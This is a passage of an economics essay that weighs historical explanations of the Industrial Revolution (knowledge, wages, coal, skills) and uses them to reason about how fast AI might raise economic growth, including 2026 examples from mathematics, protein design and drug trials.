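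Clark's result is hard to reconcile with other evidence. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose by 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series, unless they were measurement errors, implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy before industrialization.

In an appendix to the working-paper version of their study, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) explain why the two series differ. Clark's 2010 series showed a false drop of about 22 per cent between 1540 and 1550 because of an error that he corrected in 2016. Clark also weighted each change by the previous period's income shares, and using the average of the previous and current periods' shares brings the series closer together. Most of the remaining difference comes from different estimates of rents, interest rates and income shares.

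Rents are a particular weakness, because medieval tenants often paid their lords in ways that are hard to convert into a market price. Between 1250 and 1500, rents fall by 32 per cent in Clark's 2010 series but rise by 45 per cent in the 2016 series. Bouscasse and colleagues avoid this problem by inferring rents from their model until 1760. They rely more on the assumption that wages reflected what workers produced, but wages and population are among the best-recorded figures for the period. Their dating seems the more reliable of the two.

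### The lag from five starting points

The growth series offer at least three end dates for the lag. Productivity began to grow around 1600 and sped up around 1810, and Crafts's estimates of income per person accelerate sharply from about 1830. Mokyr (2003) reserves the term "modern" growth, meaning growth that is prolonged, continuous and rapid, for the nineteenth century onwards. Measured from each of the dates for knowledge, the lags are:

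| Knowledge | To 1600 | To 1810 | To 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of printing, from 1450 | 150 years | 360 years | 380 years |
| Bacon's programme, 1620 | Growth came first | 190 years | 210 years |
| Royal Society, 1660 | Growth came first | 150 years | 170 years |
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Growth came first | 98 years | 118 years |
| Watt's patent, 1769 | Growth came first | 41 years | 61 years |

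The same evidence can therefore give a lag of 380 years or 41 years, and the choice between them should depend on what AI resembles. Printing is the closer match if AI mainly makes existing knowledge easier to find, though the lag after printing also includes the time people took to learn to read. The shorter lags from Newcomen and Watt are more relevant if AI mainly produces new techniques for an economy that already has engineers, laboratories and capital markets.

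The first column fits poorly with Mokyr's theory. Slow growth probably began before Bacon published his programme, and about a century and a half before the height of the Industrial Enlightenment, which is too early for that movement to have started it. Earlier changes in knowledge might have started it instead. Bouscasse and colleagues mention that literacy rose and book prices collapsed in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and that cities with printing presses grew faster than similar cities without them. But they give equal prominence to the Reformation, the expansion of foreign trade and the rise of farmers with secure rights to their land. Mokyr can still credit the Industrial Enlightenment with turning slow growth into fast growth, which is mostly what he claims.

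### Why growth took so long

Mokyr argues that early inventors understood too little to keep improving their techniques. This explanation fits the first three centuries after printing well. Patent records show a sharp upturn in the late 1750s, and Mokyr connects Bacon's programme with innovation becoming routine in *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation*. The explanation fits the years after 1769 less well, because Britain had Watt's engine and Richard Arkwright's spinning machine by then, yet income per person grew more slowly over the rest of the century than it had before 1760.

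Lack of understanding should delay AI-driven growth less than it delayed the Industrial Revolution. Engineers can already draw on well-tested theories in physics and chemistry, and AI can add to them. The exceptions are fields such as ageing, where researchers only partly understand the causes. AI might need years to improve the explanations in those fields before many useful treatments followed.

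Population growth explains the delay in wages better than the delay in productivity. England had about 6 million people in 1740 and almost 20 million in 1860. Between 1730 and 1800, a period historians call Engels' Pause, real wages fell slightly while productivity rose. Many more workers were sharing the same land, which, under the labour demand equation, is a simpler explanation than Friedrich Engels's claim that capitalists kept the gains. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, suggests that even slow wage growth may have been a good outcome given such a surge in population.

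However, population growth could not have held wages down for centuries if productivity had been growing rapidly. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, so after a plague the population would have needed more than a hundred years to recover half of its losses. Because this response was so weak, steady productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade would eventually have doubled wages even in the medieval economy. Wages stayed low for so long mainly because productivity hardly grew.

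This cause of delay has largely disappeared, because by the twentieth century higher incomes had become associated with smaller families. But AI could similarly hold wages down while total output rises, because systems that do the same work as people add to the supply of labour. Forecasters define explosive growth by output, so it could happen during a new Engels' Pause.

Workers may also have lacked the skills to use new knowledge. In Crafts's figures, schooling added almost nothing to the quality of British labour between 1700 and 1830. Labour quality then improved by 0.13 per cent a year until 1856 and by 0.50 per cent a year from then until 1873, just as productivity growth was reaching its peak. This timing fits a skills shortage, but richer countries can also afford more schooling, so the productivity gains may have come first. Years at school are also a poor measure of the skills of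 mechanics, who learned mostly at work. A shortage of skills could still delay AI-driven growth where the work is physical and takes years to learn, but would matter less where AI can do the skilled work.

The last explanation is that growth in the whole economy is an average of growth in its parts, weighted by their size, so even rapid growth in a small industry barely raises the average at first. Cotton output grew by 7.57 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, up from 1.37 per cent before, while growth in linen rose only from 1.25 to 1.44 per cent. Mokyr estimated in *Are We Living in the Middle of an Industrial Revolution?* (1997) that the modern sector employed perhaps 10 per cent of workers as late as 1830.

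Take a modern sector that produces 2 per cent of output and grows by 10 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. Growth in the whole economy starts at 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18 per cent. The ratio of modern to traditional output starts at 2/98 and rises by a factor of 1.10/1.01 each year. The two sectors are equal when that ratio reaches 1:

t = ln(98/2) ÷ ln(1.10/1.01) = 3.892 ÷ 0.0854 ≈ 46 years

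After 20 years the modern sector has only a tenth of output, and the economy grows by 1.9 per cent a year. After 46 years the economy grows by 5.5 per cent a year, although neither sector's growth rate has changed. Mokyr's own example starts with a larger but slower-growing modern sector, with 10 per cent of output and growth of 4 per cent a year. This sector takes 74 years to reach half of output. He concludes that nobody should be surprised that the effects on the whole British economy did not appear until 1830 or 1840.

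The calculation probably understates the delay, because it ignores falling prices. Cotton became much cheaper as output grew, and buyers do not keep spending more and more of their income on shirts. But modern industries also helped traditional ones. Gas lighting, for example, let craftsmen work longer hours.

The AI sector's small initial size would delay AI-driven growth too, but the length of the delay would depend on how fast the sector grew. If an AI sector with 2 per cent of output grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 2 per cent, it would reach half of output in about ten years. At 10 per cent a year, it would need more than fifty. The faster pace would be hard to sustain. British consumption of raw cotton, for example, grew by 10.8 per cent a year between 1780 and 1800, but by only 5.4 per cent a year over the next 40 years. AI might do better than cotton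 if existing firms in every industry could adopt it without waiting for a new sector to grow.

A technology can also improve for a long time before it affects output. *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700-1870* (2009) describes a model in which an old, land-based technology improves by 3.2 per cent every 35 years and a modern one by 52 per cent. Nobody uses the modern technology at first because it costs too much. Once it becomes competitive, firms adopt it and growth rises, although the rate of technical progress has not changed. AI could follow this pattern in tasks where it is still too expensive or unreliable, so a small effect on output today would be weak evidence of a small effect later. But the model assumes that a technology can keep improving while nobody uses it, whereas steam engines improved largely because mine owners had been running them for decades.

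## Weighing coal, wages and land against knowledge

Firms use a machine when it costs less than the labour or materials it saves, so prices as well as knowledge could explain why Britain industrialized first. If French inventors knew as much as British ones but had less to gain, more knowledge would not have helped France much. AI research might then raise growth only where somebody could profit from using the results.

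Robert Allen has made the best-known case for this view. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), he argues that British labour was unusually expensive compared with machinery, so labour-saving machines were worth inventing only in Britain. His full thesis adds that cheap coal made it profitable to replace workers with engines and fuel.

### The return on a spinning jenny

Allen's main example is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves built in Lancashire in the mid-1760s. A woman at a spinning wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time, whereas a jenny had a single wheel that turned a row of spindles and a sliding bar that drew out all the threads together.

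Hargreaves was an illiterate weaver, and his spinning jenny owed nothing to science. He spent about three years getting it to work, supported by a local farmer and merchant, and Allen doubts that the project cost more than £500. This fits poorly with Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment, which was mostly a movement of educated people. Allen accepts that one exception can't refute a general theory, but the jenny shows that an important machine could come from tinkering alone.

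A spinning wheel cost about a shilling and a jenny with 24 spindles about 70. To find out whether the jenny was worth the extra money, Allen solves this equation for r, the annual rate of return:

J = Σ (w·ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, for years t = 1 to n

J is the price of the jenny, w is a spinner's wage for a full day, ΔL is the number of full days' work the jenny saves each year, and m is the yearly maintenance cost. The machine's life in years is n, which Allen puts at ten.

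In his central case, women spin on 250 days a year for 40 per cent of a full day, which makes 100 full days' work. A jenny triples what they can spin in an hour, so the same yarn takes 33 days and ΔL is 67. The rest is arithmetic:

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Spinner's wage for a full day | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Wages saved each year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
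| Maintenance each year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving each year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Annual return over ten years | 38% | 2.5% |

The returns differ so much because a jenny cost 134 days' wages in England and 311 in France. Allen calculates a return of −5.2 per cent for India, so a spinner there would have recovered only about three-quarters of the price. The Indian figure is the least certain, because he had no Indian jenny prices and estimated them from the prices of other goods.

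Other investments of the time paid about 15 per cent. When Allen varied the assumed working hours and productivity gain, the English return stayed between 12 and 59 per cent, while the French return reached 15 per cent only under the most favourable assumptions. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all of them in state-aided factories. French officials had promoted the jenny since 1771, when a government inspector sent his son to Lancashire to get one, so French manufacturers knew about it and mostly chose not to use it.

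Allen's first calculation assumed that a woman with a jenny would spin the same amount of yarn in less time. Critics replied that she would probably keep working and sell more yarn, and they calculated that this made the jenny profitable in both countries. In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), Allen accepts the more realistic assumption but reports that the jenny was still profitable only in England once he counted related work such as carding and reeling.

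### What spinners earned

Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, deny that English spinners were expensive. They collected evidence from business accounts, workhouses, spinning schools and charities. Allen had assumed that a full-time spinner produced a pound of yarn a day, but in these records only the best spinners produced as much as four pounds a week. Most earned 3 to 4 pence a day, compared with 8 pence in Allen's series for 1750.

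Allen replied that pupils in spinning schools were still learning, and that charities selected people who could not support themselves. Many of the other records do not show how many hours the women worked. He also cited new evidence from an 1823 history of the cotton trade, which put the cost of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 at 9 pence. Women on annual contracts earned about 8¼ pence a day, so spinning a pound would have taken 1.09 days.

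Humphries and Schneider (2019), in *Wages at the Wheel*, point out that in the same book three helpers supply a weaver with 12 pounds of yarn over 14 days. If one and a half or two of them were spinning and the rest were preparing the cotton, each spinner produced only about half a pound a day.

The two sides disagree less about daily earnings than about how much spinners worked. Allen's typical spinner works 40 per cent of the time at 8 pence for a full day, so she averages 3.2 pence a day, well within Humphries and Schneider's range. The return on a jenny depends on her yearly earnings. At 3.5 pence a day, Allen's equation gives a return of 59 per cent if she works 250 days a year, which is higher than his central estimate. If she works only 100 days, the return falls to 12 per cent and the jenny is no longer attractive. Humphries and Schneider say the length of the spinners' working year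 needs further research, so low daily earnings do not by themselves refute Allen.

Humphries and Schneider's evidence is a bigger problem for Allen's explanation of when spinning was mechanized. In 2015 Allen argued that spinners' earnings peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, about when the spinning inventions appeared. He left that figure out of his 2018 reply, and without it his series is flat from 1750 to 1779. Humphries and Schneider have since added 1,726 observations and still find no rise large enough to explain why inventors mechanized spinning in the 1760s. The comparison with France also needs a similar record of what French spinners were actually paid, and no one has compiled one.

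British wages may also have been high because workers were more productive. *Precocious Albion*, by Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, argues that British workers were better fed than French ones and produced more. If a British worker earned 50 per cent more and produced 50 per cent more, British labour cost no more per unit of output. The paper adds that inventions such as gas lighting, chlorine bleaching and the marine chronometer did not mainly save labour. Even in textiles, Witney, an Oxfordshire blanket town with low wages and no coal nearby, had adopted spinning jennies by 1807.

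### Coal and the growth of cities

The historian E. A. Wrigley starts from energy instead of wages. Before coal, people got most of their heat and power from plants, as firewood, charcoal, food and fodder, so the supply of land limited even the output of metal. According to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the Industrial Revolution*, covering half of Britain with woodland would have supplied enough charcoal for at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year, half of what Britain made in 1850. Wrigley calculated that British coal in 1800 yielded as much energy as 15 million acres of woodland, over a quarter of the island's area. He considers coal necessary for the Industrial Revolution but not sufficient.

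Kenneth Pomeranz uses coal to explain why Europe industrialized before China. Chinese coal lay in the north and northeast, far from the most dynamic regions in the south, whereas Britain had abundant coal within reach of its industries.

Fernihough and O'Rourke (2014), in *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution*, tested the importance of coal on 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They had no figures for local income, so they used population to measure economic activity. Their basic equation is:

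ln(population) = city effect + period effect + β · ln(closeness to coal) · Post + controls

Post is 0 before the new coal-using technologies arrived and 1 afterwards, so β measures how much more it mattered to be close to coal once people had steam engines and could smelt iron with coke. The city effect removes permanent advantages, such as being a capital. The controls include distance from the sea, suitability for growing potatoes and the country a city belonged to at the time.

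Companies might have opened coalfields because a growing city was nearby, which would reverse cause and effect. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore also predicted closeness to coal from closeness to rocks of the Carboniferous period, which often contain coal and formed long before there were cities. Closeness to coal made no difference to city size before 1750 and a large difference afterwards. The effect appeared later outside the United Kingdom, as expected if the technology spread from there.

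They then estimated how large the cities would have been in 1900 without the coal effect, and concluded that coal-using technology explains about 60 per cent of urban growth from 1750. They calculate this share in logarithms, so a fivefold increase in urban population, for example, would have been only a 1.9-fold increase without the coal effect.

The 60 per cent figure is much less certain than the comparison between cities. Some of the people who moved to coalfield towns would presumably have lived in other towns, so part of the effect may be relocation. The calculation also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Fernihough and O'Rourke define closeness as 10,000 divided by the distance in kilometres, so removing the coal effect is equivalent to moving every city 10,000 kilometres from the nearest coalfield. For a city 100 kilometres away, using 1,000 kilometres as the baseline would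 halve the effect.

A reader also cannot measure the contribution of knowledge by subtracting coal's 60 percent from 100, because coal made cities grow only after Newcomen, Watt and others had found new ways to use it. Fernihough and O'Rourke regard technological progress as the underlying force.

Gregory Clark and David Jacks reach a very different answer by asking what it would have cost to do without coal. They estimate that replacing it with Baltic timber would have cost Britain at most 4 per cent of GDP as late as the 1860s, although by then timber would have been running short. This method probably understates coal's importance because it leaves out the decades of improvement to engines that cheap fuel encouraged.

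### Mokyr's response

Mokyr calls scarcity "a steering mechanism" for technology and denies that it drives technological progress. Without coal, he argues, inventors would have worked on whatever replaced it, such as better waterwheels or engines that burned peat. He also doubts that coal determined where industry grew. The Dutch had peat and wind and could import coal by sea, but Belgium industrialized first. Coal cost 100 to 150 per cent more in Ireland than in Britain, but outside metalworking, fuel was at most 4 per cent of a manufacturer's costs. He estimates that expensive coal raised Irish costs by no more than 10 per cent, which lower wages should have more than offset.

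Timing is also a problem for explanations based on coal or wages. England had coal for centuries before it had steam engines. English wages also rose after the Black Death without leading to widespread mechanization.

Allen can answer part of this. His argument concerns wages relative to the cost of capital, and this ratio was about the same in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages. The two countries diverged after 1600, and by the eighteenth century the ratio was up to two and a half times higher in England. As for the Dutch case, he argues that the Netherlands had no cotton industry, so nobody there had a reason to invent a jenny.

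The evidence suggests that prices influenced which machines people built and where they used them, and that coal let some industries grow far beyond what woodland could have supported. Neither prices nor coal explains why Europeans could build an engine in 1712 but not in 1512. Knowledge mainly explains that change, though much of it was craft knowledge like Hargreaves's. None of these studies estimates knowledge's share as a percentage, and such a figure would not mean much because the causes depended on each other.

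### What each cause predicts for AI

If Allen is right, wages and computing costs will determine which work firms automate. Suppose an AI system does half of one worker's job, costs $30,000 to set up and $5,000 a year to run, and becomes obsolete after three years. If the worker is paid $60,000, the system saves $25,000 a year after running costs, an annual return of about 65 per cent. If the worker is paid $20,000, it saves $5,000 a year and recovers half of its setup cost. Firms would first automate expensive work in rich countries, and developers would design systems for those firms.

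Automation might still become profitable in low-wage countries fairly soon. If the costs of computing and of reorganising an office both halved, the return on replacing half of the $20,000 job would rise to about 23 per cent. Computing costs would halve in under three years even at the cautious 22 per cent annual decline that Aghion and Bunel assume, but the cost of reorganising an office would probably fall more slowly. In cotton spinning, the mule, a descendant of the jenny, had similarly become profitable in many countries by 1850.

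Wrigley's account implies that physical inputs could limit the pace of growth, and for AI the obvious candidates are electricity and chips. If the electricity available to data centres grew by 20 per cent a year and the computing done per unit of electricity by 30 per cent, computing capacity could grow by at most 56 per cent a year (1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56), however many chips were produced. If chip production grew more slowly than that, chips would be the limit.

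Electricity's share of costs is a poor guide to how tight this limit is. If electricity makes up 10 per cent of the cost of running AI, doubling its price raises the total by only 10 per cent. Expensive coal did similarly little harm in Ireland, but manufacturers there could always buy more of it. When new power stations and chip factories take years to build, one AI company can get more electricity and chips by outbidding another, but the industry's total use cannot rise until they are finished.

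If knowledge is the main driver, both constraints should loosen as AI research advances. Better algorithms get more work out of each chip, and better engineering produces more efficient chips and cheaper electricity, much as Watt's engine got more work from each ton of coal. Growth would then depend on how much progress each increase in research brings. The three predictions are compatible. A forecaster could reasonably expect prices to matter most for early adoption and physical supply to matter most for the speed of expansion.

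### From escaping land to escaping labour

Some AI forecasters predict explosive growth by comparing labour today with land before industrialization. In Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred model, output became much less dependent on land as coal and steam spread, which accounts for much of the apparent acceleration in productivity. Labour is now the hardest input to expand, and these forecasters argue that growth could take off again if AI replaces labour as coal replaced land.

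A simple formula shows what this would require. Suppose that one input is fixed, with a share s of output, and that all other inputs grow as fast as output does. If productivity grows at rate a, then output grows at g = a + (1 − s)g, which simplifies to:

g = a / s

If productivity grows by 5 per cent a decade, the fall in land's elasticity from 0.54 to 0.29 raises g from 9 to 17 per cent a decade. That was a large change by the standards of the time, but 17 per cent a decade is only 1.6 per cent a year.

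If labour is instead the fixed input, with a share of 60 per cent, and productivity grows by 1.2 per cent a year, output grows by 2 per cent a year. Halving labour's share, which is roughly what happened to land's, would raise growth to 4 per cent. For growth to reach 30 per cent without faster productivity growth, labour's share would have to fall to 4 per cent.

The argument therefore holds only if AI comes to produce a large majority of the economy's output and if the AI sector and its suppliers need very little labour.

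AI's share of output is still small, though its revenue is growing fast. In the earlier example, an AI sector that starts at 2 per cent of output and grows by 50 per cent a year would need about 14 years to reach 80 per cent. A few years of rapid growth are weak evidence that AI could sustain that pace for that long. Falling prices could also keep the sector's share small, as they did with coal. In the decade after 1875, British cotton mills burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of cotton, yet coal remained a small part of their costs.

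Much less is known about the second condition. Labour's share of income in the whole economy has not fallen much in the 2020s, and there seems to be no serious estimate for the AI supply chain. An AI company's own payroll would understate labour's share because it leaves out wages paid by suppliers. Suppose the company spends 20 per cent of its revenue on wages and 50 per cent on computing, and 30 per cent of the computing bill ends up as wages at data centres, power stations, chip factories and their suppliers. The labour share is then 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 35 per cent. A full estimate would also have to account for profits, because if a chip maker charges far more than its costs, labour's share of the chain looks low even when producing more chips would take many more workers.

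Meeting both conditions would still not guarantee explosive growth, because machines would also have to produce more machines quickly enough. If an economy invests a quarter of its output and 5 per cent of its capital wears out each year, it can grow by 30 per cent a year only if its capital stock is worth about 0.7 years' output (0.25 ÷ 0.35). Rich countries have capital worth several years' output, so factories, robots and data centres would have to produce far more relative to their cost.

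Labour is also harder to replace than land was. Coal replaced land in a few very large uses, mainly growing fuel and feeding draught animals, whereas workers do thousands of different jobs, and AI would need capable robots to do many of them. If people spent more of their income on the work that humans still did, as they already do on health care when they get richer, labour's share might stop falling long before it reached 4 per cent.

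## Asking which scarce input AI supplies: explanations, techniques or skills

Workers contribute skill as well as labour, and a lack of skill can delay an invention long after someone thinks of it. James Watt conceived the separate condenser, the part that made his steam engine so fuel-efficient, in 1765 and patented it in 1769. His first commercial engines did not run until 1776, partly because nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough for the piston to fit tightly. The ironmaster John Wilkinson solved that problem with a machine he had developed for boring cannon.

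AI could be in a similar position if it produces designs faster than anyone can build and test them. Whether it is depends on which parts of useful knowledge were scarce during industrialization and which of those AI now makes plentiful.

### Mechanical skill in 41 counties

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) looks for the scarce input by comparing English counties, some of which industrialized rapidly between the 1760s and the 1830s while others hardly changed. It tests a wide range of possible explanations and finds that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills high. In a 2020 version of the study, these two conditions strongly explain the growth of textiles across 41 counties. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal explain little.

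The wage result fits poorly with Allen's argument that high wages made machines worth inventing, although he compares countries rather than counties. The coal result seems to conflict with Fernihough and O'Rourke's finding that coal made cities grow, but many early textile mills ran on water power, and their study runs to 1900, by which time steam had largely replaced water.

If skilled workers were the limit, more ideas would have done little for a county without mechanics. Literacy, the variable closest to measuring access to written knowledge, made little difference. A modern equivalent would be an AI system that gives every country the same excellent designs, with most of the growth going to countries that already have enough machinists, electricians and laboratory technicians.

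However, the comparison can't show that ideas were unimportant. A manufacturer in Sussex could learn about Arkwright's spinning machine as easily as one in Lancashire, so the counties differed much more in skill than in the ideas available to them. Such a study can explain where in England industry grew, but not why it grew in 1780 rather than 1580.

The sample is also small, at 41 counties. A simple correlation would have to exceed about 0.31 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the data could miss a modest effect of literacy. And textiles may be a poor guide to other industries. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, studied 759 British mechanics and engineers and found that those in textiles differed from the rest.

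Meisenzahl and Mokyr distinguish macroinventions, which are new in principle, from microinventions, the many small changes that make a new machine work well enough to be profitable. They argue that British craftsmen excelled at microinventions, including for machines that foreigners had invented. Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the chief source of these skills. An English apprenticeship traditionally lasted seven years, so the supply of mechanics could not rise quickly when demand did.

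### An attitude that spread from person to person

The historian Anton Howes thinks the scarce input was what he calls an improving mentality, rather than skill. This is a habit of seeing room for improvement where others see none. In *Is Innovation in Human Nature?* he argues that it often never occurs to people to innovate, whereas most explanations of the Industrial Revolution assume that people have always recognised the choice and usually found it unprofitable. In his account, people need the improving mentality before they innovate, and they acquire it from other innovators.

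Howes draws his evidence from the lives of British innovators. According to *Capitalism's Cradle*, more than 80 per cent of them tried to spread innovation by publishing, lecturing, funding or advising others, or joining societies that promoted it. The natural philosopher Stephen Hales seemed unable to hold a conversation without suggesting improvements. George Stephenson, the railway engineer, gave tips to train operators while waiting on the platform. Only about 40 per cent of the innovators held patents, and those who did very rarely sued for infringement. Howes compares the spread of the mentality to that of a religion, which needs preachers as well as believers.

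These figures show that innovators promoted innovation, but they do not show that the promotion created more innovators. Testing this would require comparing people who met an innovator with similar people who did not. Skill and attitude are also hard to separate, because an apprentice in a good workshop could learn both from the same master. The counties with many mechanics may therefore have had many improvers too, so Kelly and colleagues' results fit an explanation based on either skill or attitude.

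If Howes is right, AI will do little for people who never think to ask it for an improvement. A system that monitored a firm's operations and suggested changes without being asked might spread the habit of seeking improvements, much as Hales did. But firms would have to install it and act on its advice, and those most willing to do so probably already have an improving mentality.

### Explanations: the mathematics of 2026

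AI's effect on propositional knowledge is clearest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the annual rate of the best previous year, when mathematicians resolved four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

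The count can't continue at that rate for long, because a list of 100 problems would run out in little more than a year. But AI is also solving many less famous problems. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the 372 are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. Only 21 per cent are counterexamples, so the model was mostly not searching for exceptions.

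Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. That is about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the roughly 234 full solutions, or at most about two months' pay for a mathematician on $100,000 a year. A few of the hardest results took more computing than this.

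Some of the results also connect distant fields, as Mokyr would expect of a broad base of knowledge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. The model used Sauer's work in solving two problems he considered as far apart as they could be.

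None of this has raised output much so far. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas. One result would let computers test certain numbers for primality with certainty instead of overwhelming probability, but existing tests were already fast and reliable enough.

Knowledge can also save effort by showing what is not worth trying. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding even slightly better approximations than today's standard methods give is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for finding them would also solve a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable. Researchers can now stop looking for such an algorithm, unless they hope to overturn that belief.

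A correct proof may still be hard to use if nobody understands it. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But when she asked a model for the main claims about one part of the proof, it assembled them from all over the paper. In Mokyr's terms, the access cost was high for an expert working unaided and much lower for one using AI. Engineers might not need to understand the proofs if AI can also apply them.

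Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. Most propositional knowledge, in Mokyr's broad sense, comes from measuring things. AI might have led to Carnot's theory sooner, but it could not have replaced Torricelli's mercury experiment, which required someone to observe how the mercury behaved.

Someone also had to choose the problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single AI agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results. This weakens Howes's constraint where a small group can pose thousands of questions for everyone. Improving thousands of different workshops is harder, because the people who know what is wrong with each one usually work there.

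### Techniques: proteins and a drug trial

A new technique has to work in the world, so it usually has to be tested there rather than on a computer. In November 2026 OpenAI tested whether its general-purpose models could design proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets in the first experiment.

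羅 (2026), in *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號*, a Taiwanese news report, describes the procedure:

1. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structure of each target and marked where the new protein should attach.
2. The model wrote programs that designed small proteins to fit there.
3. A specialised model called SolubleMPNN supplied a sequence of amino acids, the units that make up proteins, for each shape.
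4. Other specialised models selected the most promising candidates.
5. Onava, a protein company, made 322 of them and tested whether they attached to their targets.

Thirty-five did, or 10.9 per cent. In further experiments GPT-6.2 rewrote the amino-acid sequences of existing proteins and antibodies. The results below come from 羅 and from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report:

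| Task | Tested | Bound to target | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for small proteins, target MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| New sequences for small proteins, target VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| New sequences for small proteins, target PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New sequences for parts of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

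GPT-6.2 mostly did much better when it modified a molecule that already worked than when it designed a new one. Eighteenth-century mechanics were presumably also much better at modifying working machines than at designing new ones, and Meisenzahl and Mokyr's argument suggests that many small modifications can be very valuable.

The 10.9 per cent rate is below the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, although the two sets of targets were not identical. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, a laboratory has to test about 26 designs at the lower rate and about 15 at the higher one. This difference may not matter much, because eleven extra tests are a small part of the cost of developing a drug. But some targets were harder than others. Eighteen of the 35 successes were for IL-17A, a protein involved in inflammation, and only one was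 for a target called TrkA.

OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7 per cent on MotifBench, a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a given feature, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. Such scores are weaker evidence than laboratory results. OpenAI warned in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not make the models more useful in practice.

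Binding is also an early step. Researchers still have to find out whether the new proteins are stable, attach only to their targets, have the intended biological effect and are safe for patients.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is much further along. In September 2026 the company announced that the first patient had received it in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and measure the patients' loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks. Faster computers can't shorten that period, because doctors have to observe how the disease develops.

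Suppose a drug normally needs four years of discovery and eight years of trials and review. If AI cut discovery to a few weeks, the drug would still take about eight years, a third less than before. Trials and review would delay the benefits, but they wouldn't necessarily limit how many drugs arrive each year. If companies tested ten times as many good candidates in parallel, approvals could rise tenfold after the same eight-year wait.

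Running that many trials would take far more patients, doctors and money. AI could ease the shortage by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so raising the success rate to one in five would double the number of new drugs without more trials.

### Skill learned from records

AI can learn tacit skills from recordings of people using them, even if nobody can state the rules. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, reports evidence of this from a study of 5,179 customer support agents at a large software company.

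The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting for it. The assistant had learned from past conversations which patterns distinguished the best agents, and it used them to suggest replies during each conversation. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems per hour on average. The gain was 34 per cent for novices and less skilled agents, and close to zero for the most experienced and skilled. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

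The most likely explanation is that the assistant passed the habits of the best agents to the others. Agents who had used it for some time stayed more productive during software outages, when they had to work without it, so they seem to have learned from it. Craftsmen had to carry their skills from place to place, and Britain forbade them to emigrate until 1824, but a skill that an AI system has learned can be copied at almost no cost.

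Support work suited this method because the company had a written record of every conversation and could tell whether the agent had solved the problem. Similar records exist for programming and much legal and financial work, but few people have recorded what a toolmaker feels through a file or how a plumber decides that a joint is tight enough. The study also measured a rise towards the standard of the best agents, not beyond it. Such a rise is still valuable if the economy is short of competent people and not only of exceptional ones, as Kelly and colleagues' results suggest.

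### Skill learned by practice

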